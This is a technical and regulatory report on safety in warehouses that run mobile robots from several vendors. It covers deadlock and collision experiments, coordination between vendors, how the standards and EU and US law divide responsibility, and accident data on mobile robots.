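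The chance of alignment is less reassuring in a narrow corridor, where the walls force two oncoming robots onto nearly the same line and leave no room to rotate. The proof doesn't model walls, but they seem unlikely to help.

### Experiments on avoiding deadlock

A planner that looks further ahead should be able to prevent deadlocks caused by a safety layer. Şenbaşlar, Luiz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MRNAV* by removing layers from a navigation system one at a time. In this system, a central global planner finds a route through the known map, a local planner on each robot works out the next few seconds of motion, and a safety layer corrects each immediate action.

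In each test, eight simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors) flew for 300 seconds, and each received a new random destination whenever it reached its current one. The table shows results from a maze, where a robot can easily fly into a dead end.

| Layers in use | Deadlocked robots, no moving obstacles | Deadlocked robots, 200 moving obstacles | Tasks with a collision, 200 moving obstacles |
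|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 39 |
| Local planner and safety | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 22 |
| Global planner and safety | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 141 |
| Both planners, no safety | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 29 of 183 |
| All three | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 142 |

A global planner and a safety layer were enough when there were no moving obstacles. When there were, the safety layer pushed robots so far off their routes that six of the eight never found a way back, and only the local planner solved this. Removing the safety layer eliminated the deadlocks, but about one task in six then involved a collision. The full system was reliable but slower, averaging 15.4 seconds per task instead of 8.5 in the maze without moving obstacles.

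Şenbaşlar and colleagues also ran the full system for six simulated hours in a forest-like setting without a collision or deadlock. These are small simulations with flying robots, so the exact rates don't carry over to a warehouse. The robots all ran the same software, and both the local planner and the safety layer make use of that.

Robots can also avoid a deadlock by not arriving at the same time. In *LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025), each robot checks the angle between the line to the other robot and their relative velocity. If the angle is below 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), the two are nearly on a collision course, and one robot changes speed without leaving its path.

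Suppose two robots of length l are both at distance d from the point where their paths cross. For the faster one to clear that point before the slower one reaches it, it must cover d + l in less time than the slower one takes to cover d. It must therefore drive at least 1 + l/d times as fast, which is twice as fast if both are one robot length away.

The experiments used two simulated quadrotors that started at equal distances from a doorway or a crossing, with 50 runs for each method in each setting. LIVEPOINT succeeded in every run. At the doorway, the first robot reached its goal after 9.1 seconds and the second after 11.7. All four comparison methods failed in every run, as did LIVEPOINT without its speed rule. Nearly all of these failures were collisions, but one method deadlocked in all 50 runs at the crossing.

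Such all-or-nothing results suggest that the 50 runs were almost identical, so they are weaker evidence than 50 varied encounters would be. The equal starting distances were also chosen to make conflicts likely. Still, the collisions without the speed rule are informative because the remaining safety rule uses the measured distance to the other robot and the robot's own motion, but not the other robot's speed. This omission probably explains why both robots entered the doorway together. A stopping test with a stationary person has much the same gap.

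### Robots that run different software

LIVEPOINT works because the two robots end up with different speeds. If the robots came from different vendors and each followed its own rule for giving way, both might halve their speed and still arrive together. Most research avoids this problem by giving all the robots the same software.

Chandra, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games*, survey methods for navigating places such as doorways, hallways and crossings. They recommend preventing deadlocks rather than resolving them afterwards, because prevention disturbs the robots' movement less. They divide cooperative methods by whether all the robots have the same goals, but in both groups the robots run identical algorithms.

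In one method from the survey, robots normally avoid each other individually. When their average speed drops too low, the robots nearby exchange positions, draw the same grid of the area and each solve the same route-planning problem. In some tests, the success rate rose from 15% to 99%. The robots reach the same answer without a central controller because they all run the same program. Two vendors' programs could receive the same positions and still produce incompatible plans.

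The closest work on mixed software is a 2025 proposal by Veerapaneni, Tang and colleagues, *Conflict-Based Search as a Protocol*. They found no earlier published work on planning collision-free movement for robots that run different planning algorithms. To their knowledge, each robot in such a fleet currently plans alone and treats the others as moving obstacles, which slows it down and can lead to deadlock.

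In one solution, a central planner sends each vendor's software a standard request that lists the places and times a robot must avoid. The software replies with a path, the space the robot will occupy along it and a cost, or reports that it found no path. If two paths collide, the central planner uses conflict-based search, which Open-RMF's negotiation resembles, to find the lowest-cost combination that avoids the collision. Vendors never have to reveal how their planners work. The forbidden times must not be too short, or a robot can comply by waiting a tiny fraction of a second and then collide anyway.

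Veerapaneni and colleagues call their paper a proof of concept and demonstrate the method with five very different kinds of planner. The method depends on vendors reporting their costs honestly. If A's software exaggerates the cost of every detour, B's robots will make most of the detours. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of route planning for groups of robots, notes that researchers have traditionally assumed robots have no incentive to depart from the common plan. The survey leaves conflicting motives and misreporting to future work.

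Several papers from 2026 address a related but easier problem, robots with different bodies. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) gives more of the responsibility for avoiding a collision to the robot better able to avoid it, and tests this with up to 30 simulated robots and on hardware. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) tests another method on a type of robot not included in its training, one that can only drive forwards.

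With three or more robots, checking each pair separately isn't enough. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the example of a car-like robot that brakes for a robot ahead. Braking reduces its ability to turn, and it may need to turn to avoid a third robot crossing its path. Each response may be safe for one encounter, but the robot can carry out only one action at a time. All three papers apply one common method to the whole team, so they don't show what happens when each manufacturer uses its own.

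### Other faults that involve more than one robot

Only one of the faults below, poor tracking of another robot, comes from an experiment. The others are inferences from how the systems work.

A robot that relies on its own laser scanner can misjudge another robot's size and motion. Jeong, Ga and colleagues (2022), in *Layered Cost-Map-Based Traffic Management for Multiple Automated Mobile Robots*, had two real robots from Hyundai Robotics swap places. When the robots relied on their scanners, the other robot's apparent size kept changing, and after the two had turned, the limited viewing angle made the other robot appear to have stopped. The robots tracked each other better when they shared their positions through a central server, but this helps only if every vendor's robots take part.

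**Parts that a scanner misses.** In another of Jeong and colleagues' tests, the scanner registered a desk as four small dots, one for each leg, and the robot drove underneath it. A forklift's lowered forks could cause a similar error, because the beam of a scanner mounted 15 cm above the floor may pass over them. Suppose a parked forklift's forks stick out 1.2 m towards one of B's AMRs. When the AMR detects the forklift's body at 1.8 m, the tips of the forks are only 0.6 m away. If the AMR was driving at 1.5 m/s, it would hit them at about 1.4 m/s.

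If each vendor's integrator makes its own map, the maps may not match. One may be slightly rotated relative to another. A difference of half a degree puts the same coordinates about 52 cm apart 60 m from the centre of rotation, so a coordinator could calculate half a metre of clearance where there is none. The maps may also differ because only one vendor has added a new rack to its map.

**Mismatched clocks.** When robots share a schedule, a clock error means a robot isn't where the schedule shows it. If B's clock is five seconds slow, an AMR leaving the corridor at 1.2 m/s will still have 6 m to go when the schedule shows it outside, and a forklift that enters on time will meet it.

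**Sensor interference.** A laser scanner measures distance from the reflection of its own light, but it might also pick up light from another robot's scanner. The most likely result is a false detection and an unnecessary stop. The stop is safe for people nearby, but it could start a traffic jam that neither vendor can reproduce using only its own robots.

**An emergency stop can reach only one fleet.** Suppose a pallet falls on someone at the crossing, and a colleague presses a stop button connected only to A's system. A's forklifts stop, but B's AMRs keep driving. They may treat the stopped forklifts as obstacles and steer around them, towards the people who have come to help.

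Stopping every robot also has drawbacks, since one may stop in front of an emergency exit. *No Need to Stop the Fleet* (2026) proposes closing only the area around a faulty AGV. Healthy robots inside leave along the area's edge, on paths the planner has checked for collisions, while the faulty one stays. In the paper's five-robot example, three robots change routes and the other two continue on theirs. The method assumes a planner that can redirect every robot nearby. At the example site, A's fleet control could clear its own forklifts from the closed area while B's AMRs kept driving in.

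## Who is responsible for coordination when no vendor supplies the whole site?

Someone needs authority over both vendors' software to close an area to both fleets or to make both book the corridor before the lift. On a site with one make of robot, the supplier normally has that authority. On a mixed site, standards and laws divide the work among robot makers, integrators and the user, and the user is responsible for most of the coordination unless a contract assigns it to someone else.

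### How R15.08 divides the work

Each part of the American R15.08 series is for a different party and has its own term for a robot's surroundings.

| Part | Party | Term | At the example site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | Maker | Specified operating environment | Vendor B designs its AMRs for dry, level floors and trained staff |
| 2 (2023) | Integrator | Deployed operating environment | The warehouse as the integrator finds it, with a slope at the loading dock |
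| 3 (2026) | User | Current operating environment | The warehouse today, with a new rack and more people on foot |

Integrators of mobile robots had only general machinery safety requirements to follow until Part 2 of the R15.08 standard came out in October 2023, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *ANSI/A3 R15.08-2 Safety Standard for Industrial Mobile Robot Systems and Applications*. Part 2 added specific requirements, including some for how robots interact with workstations, chargers and other equipment.

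According to The Robot Report, the integrator must assess the installation's risks using one of two general methods, ISO 12100 or ANSI B11.0. It must reduce the risks to an acceptable level and tell the user about those that remain, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The user then develops training and safe work practices from this information. At the example site, the integrator would notice that the dock slopes although vendor B specified a level floor, and would either slow the AMRs there or keep them away.

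A company's role depends on the work it does. *Fetch Robotics Announces Full Conformance with R15.08* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2021), a vendor announcement, explains that anyone who adds an attachment to an AMR becomes a "system manufacturer", responsible for the safety of the result. According to The Robot Report, a user who modifies a robot or a system also takes on the maker's or integrator's duties. MiR's *System manufacturer*, a page from the manual for one of its robots, makes whoever designs and commissions the installation responsible for the risk assessment, the floor markings and the instructions for the user. A user whose own technicians set up a fleet could therefore become its integrator without intending to.

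Part 3, A3's *American National Standard for Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), came out on 23 April 2026. It is meant to help users keep risk acceptable over the whole life of the installation, according to the abstract in ANSI's *Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026).

The series is voluntary, so users who want their integrators to comply with Part 2 have to insist on it, as The Robot Report advises.

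### Managing change

The abstract of Part 3 emphasises "management of change", which means reviewing a change for new risks before making it. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The person who plans the change reports it.
2. A qualified person compares it with the assumptions in the existing risk assessment.
3. If an assumption no longer holds, the companies concerned reassess the risk and choose protective measures.
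4. The user tests these measures on the floor.
5. The user updates the zone plan and the training, and records who approved the change.

Part 3 applies this to both the robot application and the current operating environment. A new attachment or a higher speed changes the application, while a new rack or a wet floor changes the environment even if nobody modifies a robot. The abstract doesn't define "current operating environment", but it presumably means the site as it is now, which may differ from the site the integrator assessed.

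Changes to the environment are easier to miss than robot purchases. Buying ten AMRs involves several departments, but a shift manager can move a rack in an afternoon, and a vendor can change how its robots choose routes with an overnight software update. For vendor A's forklifts, an update to vendor B's AMRs is a change in the environment, and the user can review it only if B announces it.

### ISO 3691-4, and robots with arms

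ISO 3691-4 has no separate part for users. ISO lists machine makers and safety authorities as the standard's main audience, and employers among the others it may affect. The maker's handbook must cover the application, floor condition, routine maintenance and modifications to the truck. These requirements are in the chapter on information for use, which also contains the requirements for commissioning. A user therefore depends heavily on what the maker has written. The user also selects what the standard calls "authorized persons", who need training on the specific hazards.

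ISO defines a "driverless truck system" as one or more trucks and the equipment that controls them, which can include traffic control. Two fleets with separate fleet controls are probably two such systems, so each can pass commissioning without anyone testing the two together.

According to *AMR mobile robot for production logistics*, a guide from the Belgian technology centre Sirris, the user must also keep to the robot's intended use, train staff, control access to zones and provide protective equipment. The user is responsible for disposing of the robots and their batteries safely, unless a detailed contract assigns this to someone else.

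If one of B's AMRs carries an arm, ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robot arms, is also relevant. In the 2025 edition, Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the application and the "cell", meaning the arm with its tools, fixtures and safeguards. ISO standards don't cover users' duties in detail, so the American version, R15.06, adds a Part 3. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Part 3 covers operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices. Outside the United States, users must look for most of their duties in handbooks, contracts and national law.

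### When EU law treats several machines as one

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, applies from 20 January 2027, though some guides still give 14 January, the date before the text was corrected. It replaces a 2006 directive, but dealers may still supply machines that a manufacturer placed on the market under the old rules. A mixed fleet can therefore include some robots built under the old law and others under the new one.

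The Regulation gives most duties to the manufacturer, who must assess the risks, compile technical documents, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark. A company that builds a machine for its own use is also a manufacturer. For most mobile robots, the manufacturer can assess conformity itself, but an outside body must be involved if the safety functions rely on machine learning that keeps changing the machine's behaviour.

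For a mixed fleet, a lot depends on whether the robots are separate machines or one "assembly". Several machines count as one if, to achieve the same end, they "are arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole". The assembly then needs a manufacturer of its own, which could be the integrator or the user. That company has three duties that the individual robot makers do not have:

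- It must include the risks from interactions between the machines in its risk assessment.
- The safety-related controls must work coherently across the whole assembly.
- A stop control, including an emergency stop, must also stop related equipment if it would be dangerous for that equipment to keep running.

The last duty applies to any machines designed to work together, and would keep B's AMRs from driving on after a stop button halts A's forklifts.

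The European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, which defined an assembly of machines in almost the same way, used three criteria: the machines have a common function, the operation of one directly affects the others, and they share a control system. With separate controls, A's and B's fleets meet the second criterion in the corridor, and arguably the first, but fail the third, so they are probably separate machines. Under one fleet control system, they come much closer to an assembly, although each robot still navigates and stops by itself. The fleets are harder to classify if they share only a coordinator that books the crossing, the corridor and the lift.

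This gives users an incentive to leave the two fleets unconnected, even though unconnected fleets are more likely to get in each other's way. Leaving them unconnected probably avoids the duty to assess their interactions as one machine, whereas connecting them may require the user to find a manufacturer for the combined system, with the paperwork this involves.

Fleet control software sold separately can count as a safety component if it performs a safety function, and its supplier then has a manufacturer's duties. It may perform one even though most suppliers would say it only manages traffic. Suppose a risk assessment accepts fast driving in the corridor because fleet control never sends a robot in while people are there. A failure of fleet control would then raise the risk of injury, which is how the Regulation defines the failure of a safety function. An integrator who wants to keep fleet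 control from becoming a safety component would need to protect people by other means.

### When a modification creates a new manufacturer

A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine becomes its manufacturer under the Regulation. The modification can be physical or digital. It must meet all of these conditions:

- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
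- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose the user fits A's forklifts with a taller load frame that A never planned for, and the forklifts now need extra weight at the bottom to keep from tipping over. This is a substantial modification, so the user has to declare on its own responsibility that the forklifts conform. If the change affects only some machines in an assembly, the duties cover only those machines, provided the risk assessment shows this.

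Adding B's AMRs to the same aisle may well increase the risk from A's forklifts, but the remedy could be as simple as a lower speed limit or a different waiting place. Because neither adds a guard or a protective device, the user would not then become the forklifts' manufacturer, even if the forklifts are now more dangerous.

### The supervisory function

The Regulation also has new rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", mobile machines that can work without constant operator involvement. Both A's forklifts and B's AMRs seem to qualify. Outside an enclosed zone, such a machine must detect people, domestic animals and any other obstacle that could create a risk. Another robot can be such an obstacle, so the requirement goes further than a test with a stationary person.

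Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The supervisor may use it only to start or stop the machine or to move it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, for example by camera, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions, even when a supervisor orders an action.

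Fleet control does much more than this, so the supervisory function seems to be separate, although a supplier could show both on one screen. The Regulation also describes the supervisory function for each machine, not for the site. One person could supervise A's forklifts and another B's AMRs, each with a complete view of one fleet, and neither would have to know what the other fleet is doing.

### Who pays after an injury in the EU

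The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, determines which companies must compensate an injured person even if they were not at fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older robots.

The Directive now explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server. A supplier of defective fleet control software can therefore be liable, whether the software is a product in its own right or a component of someone else's. The Directive excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially. This would probably protect volunteers who contribute to Open-RMF, but not a company that sells a product containing it.

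A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can expect to use together with it, including connected products. A manufacturer whose robots support VDA 5050 would struggle to argue that it could not foresee them sharing a floor with other manufacturers' robots. It is less clear whether two unconnected fleets in the same aisle are products "used together".

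Companies that are liable for the same injury are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then try to recover a share from the others. For example, if a court finds defects in both B's AMR and the fleet control, the victim doesn't have to work out how much each contributed. A contract cannot limit what a company owes the victim, but it can settle how the companies divide the compensation between them. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as a manufacturer here too, except for defects in parts that its modification did not affect.

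The victim still has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presumes a defect if the company fails to do so, which gives companies a reason to keep reliable records. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes an independent monitor to produce such records, with eleven requirements that a third party can check. The monitor has not been tried in practice, and the paper offers no empirical validation. The paper also notes that a check can fail while its records look normal if its reference values come from an unusual start-up period.

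The Directive mainly covers makers and suppliers. The user's duties as an employer come from other EU rules, which member states put into national law. Directive 2009/104/EC requires work equipment to be inspected after installation if its safety depends on how it is installed, and requires special inspections after events such as modifications and accidents. The older framework directive, 89/391/EEC, requires employers who share a workplace to coordinate their safety measures. This comes close to a legal duty to coordinate, but it binds employers, and a vendor with robots on site may have no staff there.

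### Employers' duties in the United States

The General Duty Clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires American employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm to their employees. OSHA, the federal agency that enforces the act, has no standard specifically for robots, but its inspectors can use this clause instead. Industry standards such as R15.08 can help show that the industry recognises a hazard.

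OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical guide for inspectors and others, describes what the agency considers good practice. Most of it concerns fixed arms, but its division of work between employer and integrator also suits a mobile fleet. The employer should make compliance with the safety standard a term of the integrator's contract. Before the first start, the integrator should test the installation on site and the employer should verify the results. The employer then has to keep the installation compliant, for example by measuring stopping performance periodically and checking that nobody has changed the safety settings. An employer that integrates the robots itself should meet the integrator's requirements. The guide also warns that where two robot applications share space, one robot can hit a worker who is busy with the other.

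When several companies work on one site, OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) allows inspectors to cite more than one of them for the same hazard. It has four roles, and one company can have several:

- A **creating employer** caused the hazard.
- An **exposing employer** has its own staff exposed to it.
- A **correcting employer** is responsible for fixing it, for instance because it maintains the safety equipment.
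- A **controlling employer** has general supervisory authority over the site, including the power to have hazards corrected.

An exposing employer that cannot fix a hazard must ask the responsible company to fix it, warn its own staff and take other reasonable measures. A contractor whose packers use the crossing at the example site cannot reprogram the robots, but it can complain to the user and send its packers another way.

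Control can come from a contract or from practice. In one of OSHA's examples, a construction manager has no contractual authority over safety. But the manager sets the work schedule, which determines whether a subcontractor's staff start before the guardrails are up, so OSHA treats the manager as a controlling employer. A company that only reports violations to the owner is not a controlling employer. By the same logic, an on-site company that decides when each fleet may use the main aisle might have control over safety, regardless of its contract. A remote software supplier seems less likely to qualify, because it has no general authority over the site.

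The policy has survived numerous court challenges, according to Safety+Health's *Workplace exposure*, but it lets OSHA cite creating, correcting and controlling employers only for violating an OSHA standard. Under the General Duty Clause, OSHA can cite only exposing employers. If no specific OSHA standard covers a hazard between two fleets, OSHA cannot use the policy to cite the integrator or either vendor unless that company's own staff were exposed.

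### The duties compared

| Party | Before start-up | When the site changes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Build a safe robot, state its limits, provide instructions | Correct its own products if they do not conform (EU) | Need not assess another vendor's fleet |
| Fleet control supplier | Manufacturer's duties if the software is a safety component (EU) | Can be liable for defective software (EU) | No part of R15.08 of its own |
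| Integrator | Assess and reduce the installation's risks, document the rest, test on site | None, unless someone hires it again | Its assessment becomes outdated |
| User | Train staff, verify the tests | Manage the change and keep risk acceptable | Has the duty but often lacks the vendors' data |
| Other employer on site (US) | Protect its own staff | Report hazards, warn staff, take other measures | Usually can't change the robots |

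### A second vendor arrives after a year

Suppose an integrator commissions vendor A's forklifts at the example site in spring 2027. A year later, the user buys ten AMRs from vendor B, whose technicians map the floor and set up B's fleet control software. The AMRs carry bins stacked to head height, and the software makes them wait at the mouth of the side aisle until the crossing is clear.

A packer employed by the user walks past a waiting AMR and stops in the main aisle, 0.8 m in front of one of A's forklifts. The forklift is driving at 1.5 m/s on a route that A's fleet control has released. The forklift's scanner could not detect the packer behind the AMR. With the same reaction time and braking as in the earlier examples, the forklift hits the packer at about 1.24 m/s.

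Both robots worked as their makers intended, and the order was valid. The forklift would have stopped in time if it had been travelling below 1.0 m/s. Moving the AMRs' waiting place back a few metres would have given the forklift's scanner an earlier view of the packer. A's settings control the speed, and B's control the waiting place.

Vendor A's truck stops for a stationary person it can detect in time. ISO 3691-4 doesn't require it to stop for someone who steps out at close range. Under EU liability law, the packer could argue that Vendor A should have foreseen other robots blocking the scanner's view. Vendor A could reply that it made the truck's speed adjustable and that the right speed at a particular crossing depends on the site.

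The first integrator assessed a crossing that had a clear view, and its assessment was correct in 2027. R15.08-2 gives the integrator no obvious duty to return and reassess the crossing. This would be different if the user had mentioned plans for a second fleet or if the contract had included later changes.

**Vendor B** acted as the integrator of its own AMRs at a site that already had forklifts, so its risk assessment should have considered what a waiting AMR would block from view. B could have moved the waiting place without anyone's permission. But it may not have known how fast the forklifts drove, and it had no authority to slow them down.

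The user had the broadest duty because it was the only party that dealt with both vendors. Management of change should have led it to compare the first integrator's assumptions with the new situation. In the United States, R15.08 does not cover plain AGVs such as A's forklifts, so a user who applies Part 3 to the AMRs would treat the forklifts as part of the AMRs' environment. The user would still have to check how the AMRs affect the forklifts' safety, although Part 3 may not require that check.

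The user probably did not become a manufacturer under EU law, because the two fleets have separate controls and are therefore unlikely to be an assembly, and neither remedy adds a protective device. The user still had its duties as an employer. In the United States, it was the exposing employer, and OSHA could cite it under the General Duty Clause if the agency could show a recognised hazard and a practical way to reduce it.

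If the packer worked for a contractor instead, the contractor would be the exposing employer under American rules, even though it controlled neither fleet. The user would have created the hazard, but if its own staff never used the crossing, OSHA could cite the user only for violating a specific standard, such as one on aisles or industrial trucks.

Several practical tasks have no clear owner in these laws or in the published descriptions of the standards.

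| Task | Closest existing duty | What no document assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Check A's settings before B's robots arrive | The user manages the change | Vendor A has no duty to take part |
| Compare routes, waiting places and detection fields | Each integrator assesses its own installation | Neither vendor has to give the other its data |
| Decide who goes first at the crossing | Each fleet control manages its own traffic | Nobody has to approve a common rule |
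| Stop both fleets with one button | EU law requires it for machines designed to work together | Nobody has to provide it for separate fleets |
| Retest both fleets after an update to one | The user keeps risk acceptable | Vendors do not have to warn each other |

A standard for users can't close most of these gaps, because it can't oblige a vendor to answer questions about robots it did not sell. VDA 5050 doesn't help either, since safety responsibility is outside its scope.

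### One responsible integrator or shared duties

One solution is to make a single integrator responsible for the whole floor. The Robotics and Automation News trade article *Autonomous Mobile Robots Deliver on the Promise of Safer Operations* describes the integrator as ensuring that the facility's entire system is safe. In the accident above, such an integrator would have covered both the waiting place and the forklifts' speed in one risk assessment. The user would also have one company to call, and that company could sign for the fleets if EU law treats them as an assembly.

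An integrator can take responsibility only for what it can inspect and change. Vendors may refuse to reveal how their software plans routes, and they can update it after the integrator has left. An integrator that accepts these risks will charge for them. The user may also come to depend on the integrator as much as it once depended on a single robot vendor, a dependence many buyers of mixed fleets want to avoid.

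Another trade article, Process Online's *Achieving a safe mobile robot installation*, describes safety as a joint effort in which the maker, integrator and user must clarify their roles. Sharing duties makes sense because each company knows something the others don't: the maker knows the robot's limits, the integrator knows the installation, and the user is on site when someone moves a rack. It also lets vendors come and go without a new contract for the whole site.

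Vendors A and B typically each have a contract with the user but none with each other, so both can fulfil their contracts while neither is responsible for the crossing. If both contracts only require the vendor to "cooperate on safety", the user will find it difficult to prove that B should have told A about a waiting place.

For a site like the example, a combination is probably most workable. The user appoints one integrator for the shared areas and keeps it under contract after commissioning. The vendors stay responsible for their own robots, but their contracts require them to supply stopping distances and waiting places, announce software updates in advance and make the changes the integrator requests at the crossing, the corridor and the lift. The contracts also need to specify who may restart the robots after an accident and who keeps the records from both fleets.

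The user is still responsible for its own employees, whichever company draws up the traffic plan, and it has to notice when a change on the floor means the integrator should come back.

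## What do accident records show about mobile robots and mixed fleets?

Accident records show that mobile robots have broken people's legs and feet, and that a few have killed someone. They can't show whether mixed fleets are more dangerous than fleets from a single maker, because none of the main datasets lists which makes of robot were in use at the site.

After the hypothetical accident at the crossing, the employer would probably report that an AGV struck an employee. It would have no particular reason to mention the waiting AMR that had blocked the scanner's view, so a researcher using the report would count the accident as involving only one robot.

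### Severe injuries reported to OSHA

Since 2015, employers under OSHA's federal authority have had to report every work injury that leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the reports for 2015 to 2022. Of these, 54 involved stationary robots and led to 66 injuries, mostly lost fingers or broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and led to 27 injuries, most often broken legs and feet.

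This pattern makes sense for machines that drive along the floor. Sanders and colleagues call for collision avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. A scanner mounted 15 cm above the floor would not fully meet this requirement, because it can detect a shin but not the toes in front of it.

Twenty-three accidents in eight years is about three a year. OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses* counts 5,186 severe injuries involving forklifts from 2015 to 2024, or about 519 a year. That is about 180 times the mobile robot figure, but the ratio doesn't measure relative safety. There are far more forklifts, nobody has published the hours that either kind of machine ran, and the forklift figure may include some driverless ones.

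The reports also cover only about half of American workers. They leave out deaths, accidents on public streets and most accidents in states that run their own safety programmes. OSHA says some employers don't report, and warns against treating the data as representative of all workers.

OSHA's classification codes do not single out mobile robots either, and two AGV accidents from 2021 have different codes. RecallCheck's *UPS*, a copy of an OSHA report from Texas, describes an AGV carrying a pole that struck an employee in the chest. That accident is coded under powered vehicles. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview* describes an employee in Missouri who was working on a stalled AGV when a second one hit him. That accident is coded under rolling equipment "other than powered vehicle". Finding such accidents therefore requires searching the written descriptions. The Texas description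 is two sentences long and gives neither the AGV's speed nor how far the pole stuck out.

### Compensation claims in Ohio

Insurance claims include many smaller injuries that never reach OSHA. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched claims for words such as "robot", "AGV", "AMR" and "driverless". They found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read each one and confirmed 1,076 as robot-related.

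Of these claims, 937 involved fixed robots and 64 involved mobile ones. The descriptions, usually one to three sentences, were too vague to classify the other 75. The share of mobile robots is therefore between 6% and 13%. In one case, an employee reached under an AGV for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand.

"Robot-related" is broad enough here to include back strains from lifting robot parts, and in 202 claims the robot had no power. The reviewers classed only 34 robots in the whole dataset as autonomous or automatic, so at least 30 of the 64 mobile robots must have been classed as "collaborative" or "undetermined".

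Suresh and colleagues call their total an undercount. The state insurer covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers, and most very large employers insure themselves. This is a serious gap for studying mixed fleets, which seem to be mainly an issue for large plants. The data include 291 claims from motor vehicle manufacturing, but the biggest factories are probably underrepresented. Transport, warehousing and utilities together account for only four claims in twenty years.

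The number of robot claims fell by 51% over the period, and the researchers suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. That may be true of fixed robots, which dominate the data, but the fall is little evidence about standards for mobile robots, because the American one, R15.08-1, came out only in 2020, the last year of the study. The researchers also could not calculate injury rates, because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers, and they had no figures for the number of robots.

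### Deaths

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, seven of them involving mobile robots. The data came from a national census of deaths at work, which government statisticians compile from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news and other documents. The census covers every state and all kinds of employer, so it has fewer gaps than the injury data.

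Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 deaths. Where the description gave the type of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, so people were often trying to restart a stopped machine when they died. A mixed fleet that often jams would expose workers to this risk more often, although no dataset tests this.

Layne searched for "AGV", "driverless" and several similar terms but not for "AMR", and thinks the search missed some deaths. Even with access to restricted files, Layne could not search for brand names, because the statisticians remove proprietary information from the descriptions. Different search terms would therefore not have made it possible to compare makes.

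| Study | Period | What counts as a case | Robot cases | With mobile robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | 2001–2020 | Compensation claim in Ohio | 1,076 | 64 (6%) |
| Sanders and colleagues | 2015–2022 | Hospital admission, amputation or eye loss, under federal OSHA | 77 | 23 (30%) |
| Layne | 1992–2017 | Death at work in the United States | 41 | 7 (17%) |

Mobile robots account for a much larger share of the severe injuries than of the Ohio claims. This may be because a moving vehicle does more harm than a pinch or a strain at a robot arm, or because the severe injury data start in 2015, when mobile robots were more common than in 2001. These figures can't separate the two explanations. Adding the columns together could also count some accidents twice, because an accident in Ohio could appear both as a claim and as a severe injury report.

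### Robots that start moving unexpectedly

*Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025) looks for patterns instead of totals. The study applies network analysis, which groups factors that tend to occur together, to 303 accident reports. It arrives at seven types:

1. a robot activating unexpectedly
2. wrong commands
3. "blind automation danger"
4. communication errors that involve sensors or signals
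5. ergonomic injuries
6. "secondary robot intrusion"
7. familiar workplace hazards that persist when robots assist with the work

Unexpected activation accounted for over 60% of the accidents. Communication errors became more frequent in the later years. "Secondary robot intrusion", the accident type most relevant to a fleet, presumably means that a second robot enters a space where someone is dealing with the first. The category doesn't isolate mixed fleets, because this can also happen with two robots from the same vendor. The study also covers industrial robots in general, many of which are fixed in place.

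A worker's death at a water bottling plant in December 2015 illustrates the danger of a mobile robot activating unexpectedly. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the accident, based on preliminary data. The plant's driverless forklifts stopped and sounded an alarm when a sensor detected an obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets, stuck to the forks and set off these alarms.

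Investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator reached under the raised forks to pull away a strip of plastic that was blocking the forklift's sensor. He was probably outside the sensor's detection field, so once the plastic was gone, the field was clear and the forklift resumed its task, lowering its forks onto him. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers should press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, so that the vehicle can't restart without a manual reset. Signs on the vehicle also warned people not to stand beneath raised forks.

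The sensor worked as designed, detecting the plastic and then detecting that it was gone. The safe procedure depended on a worker remembering one extra step during an alarm that went off all the time. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) advises employers to include such manufacturer's requirements in their own written procedures and to check that staff follow them.

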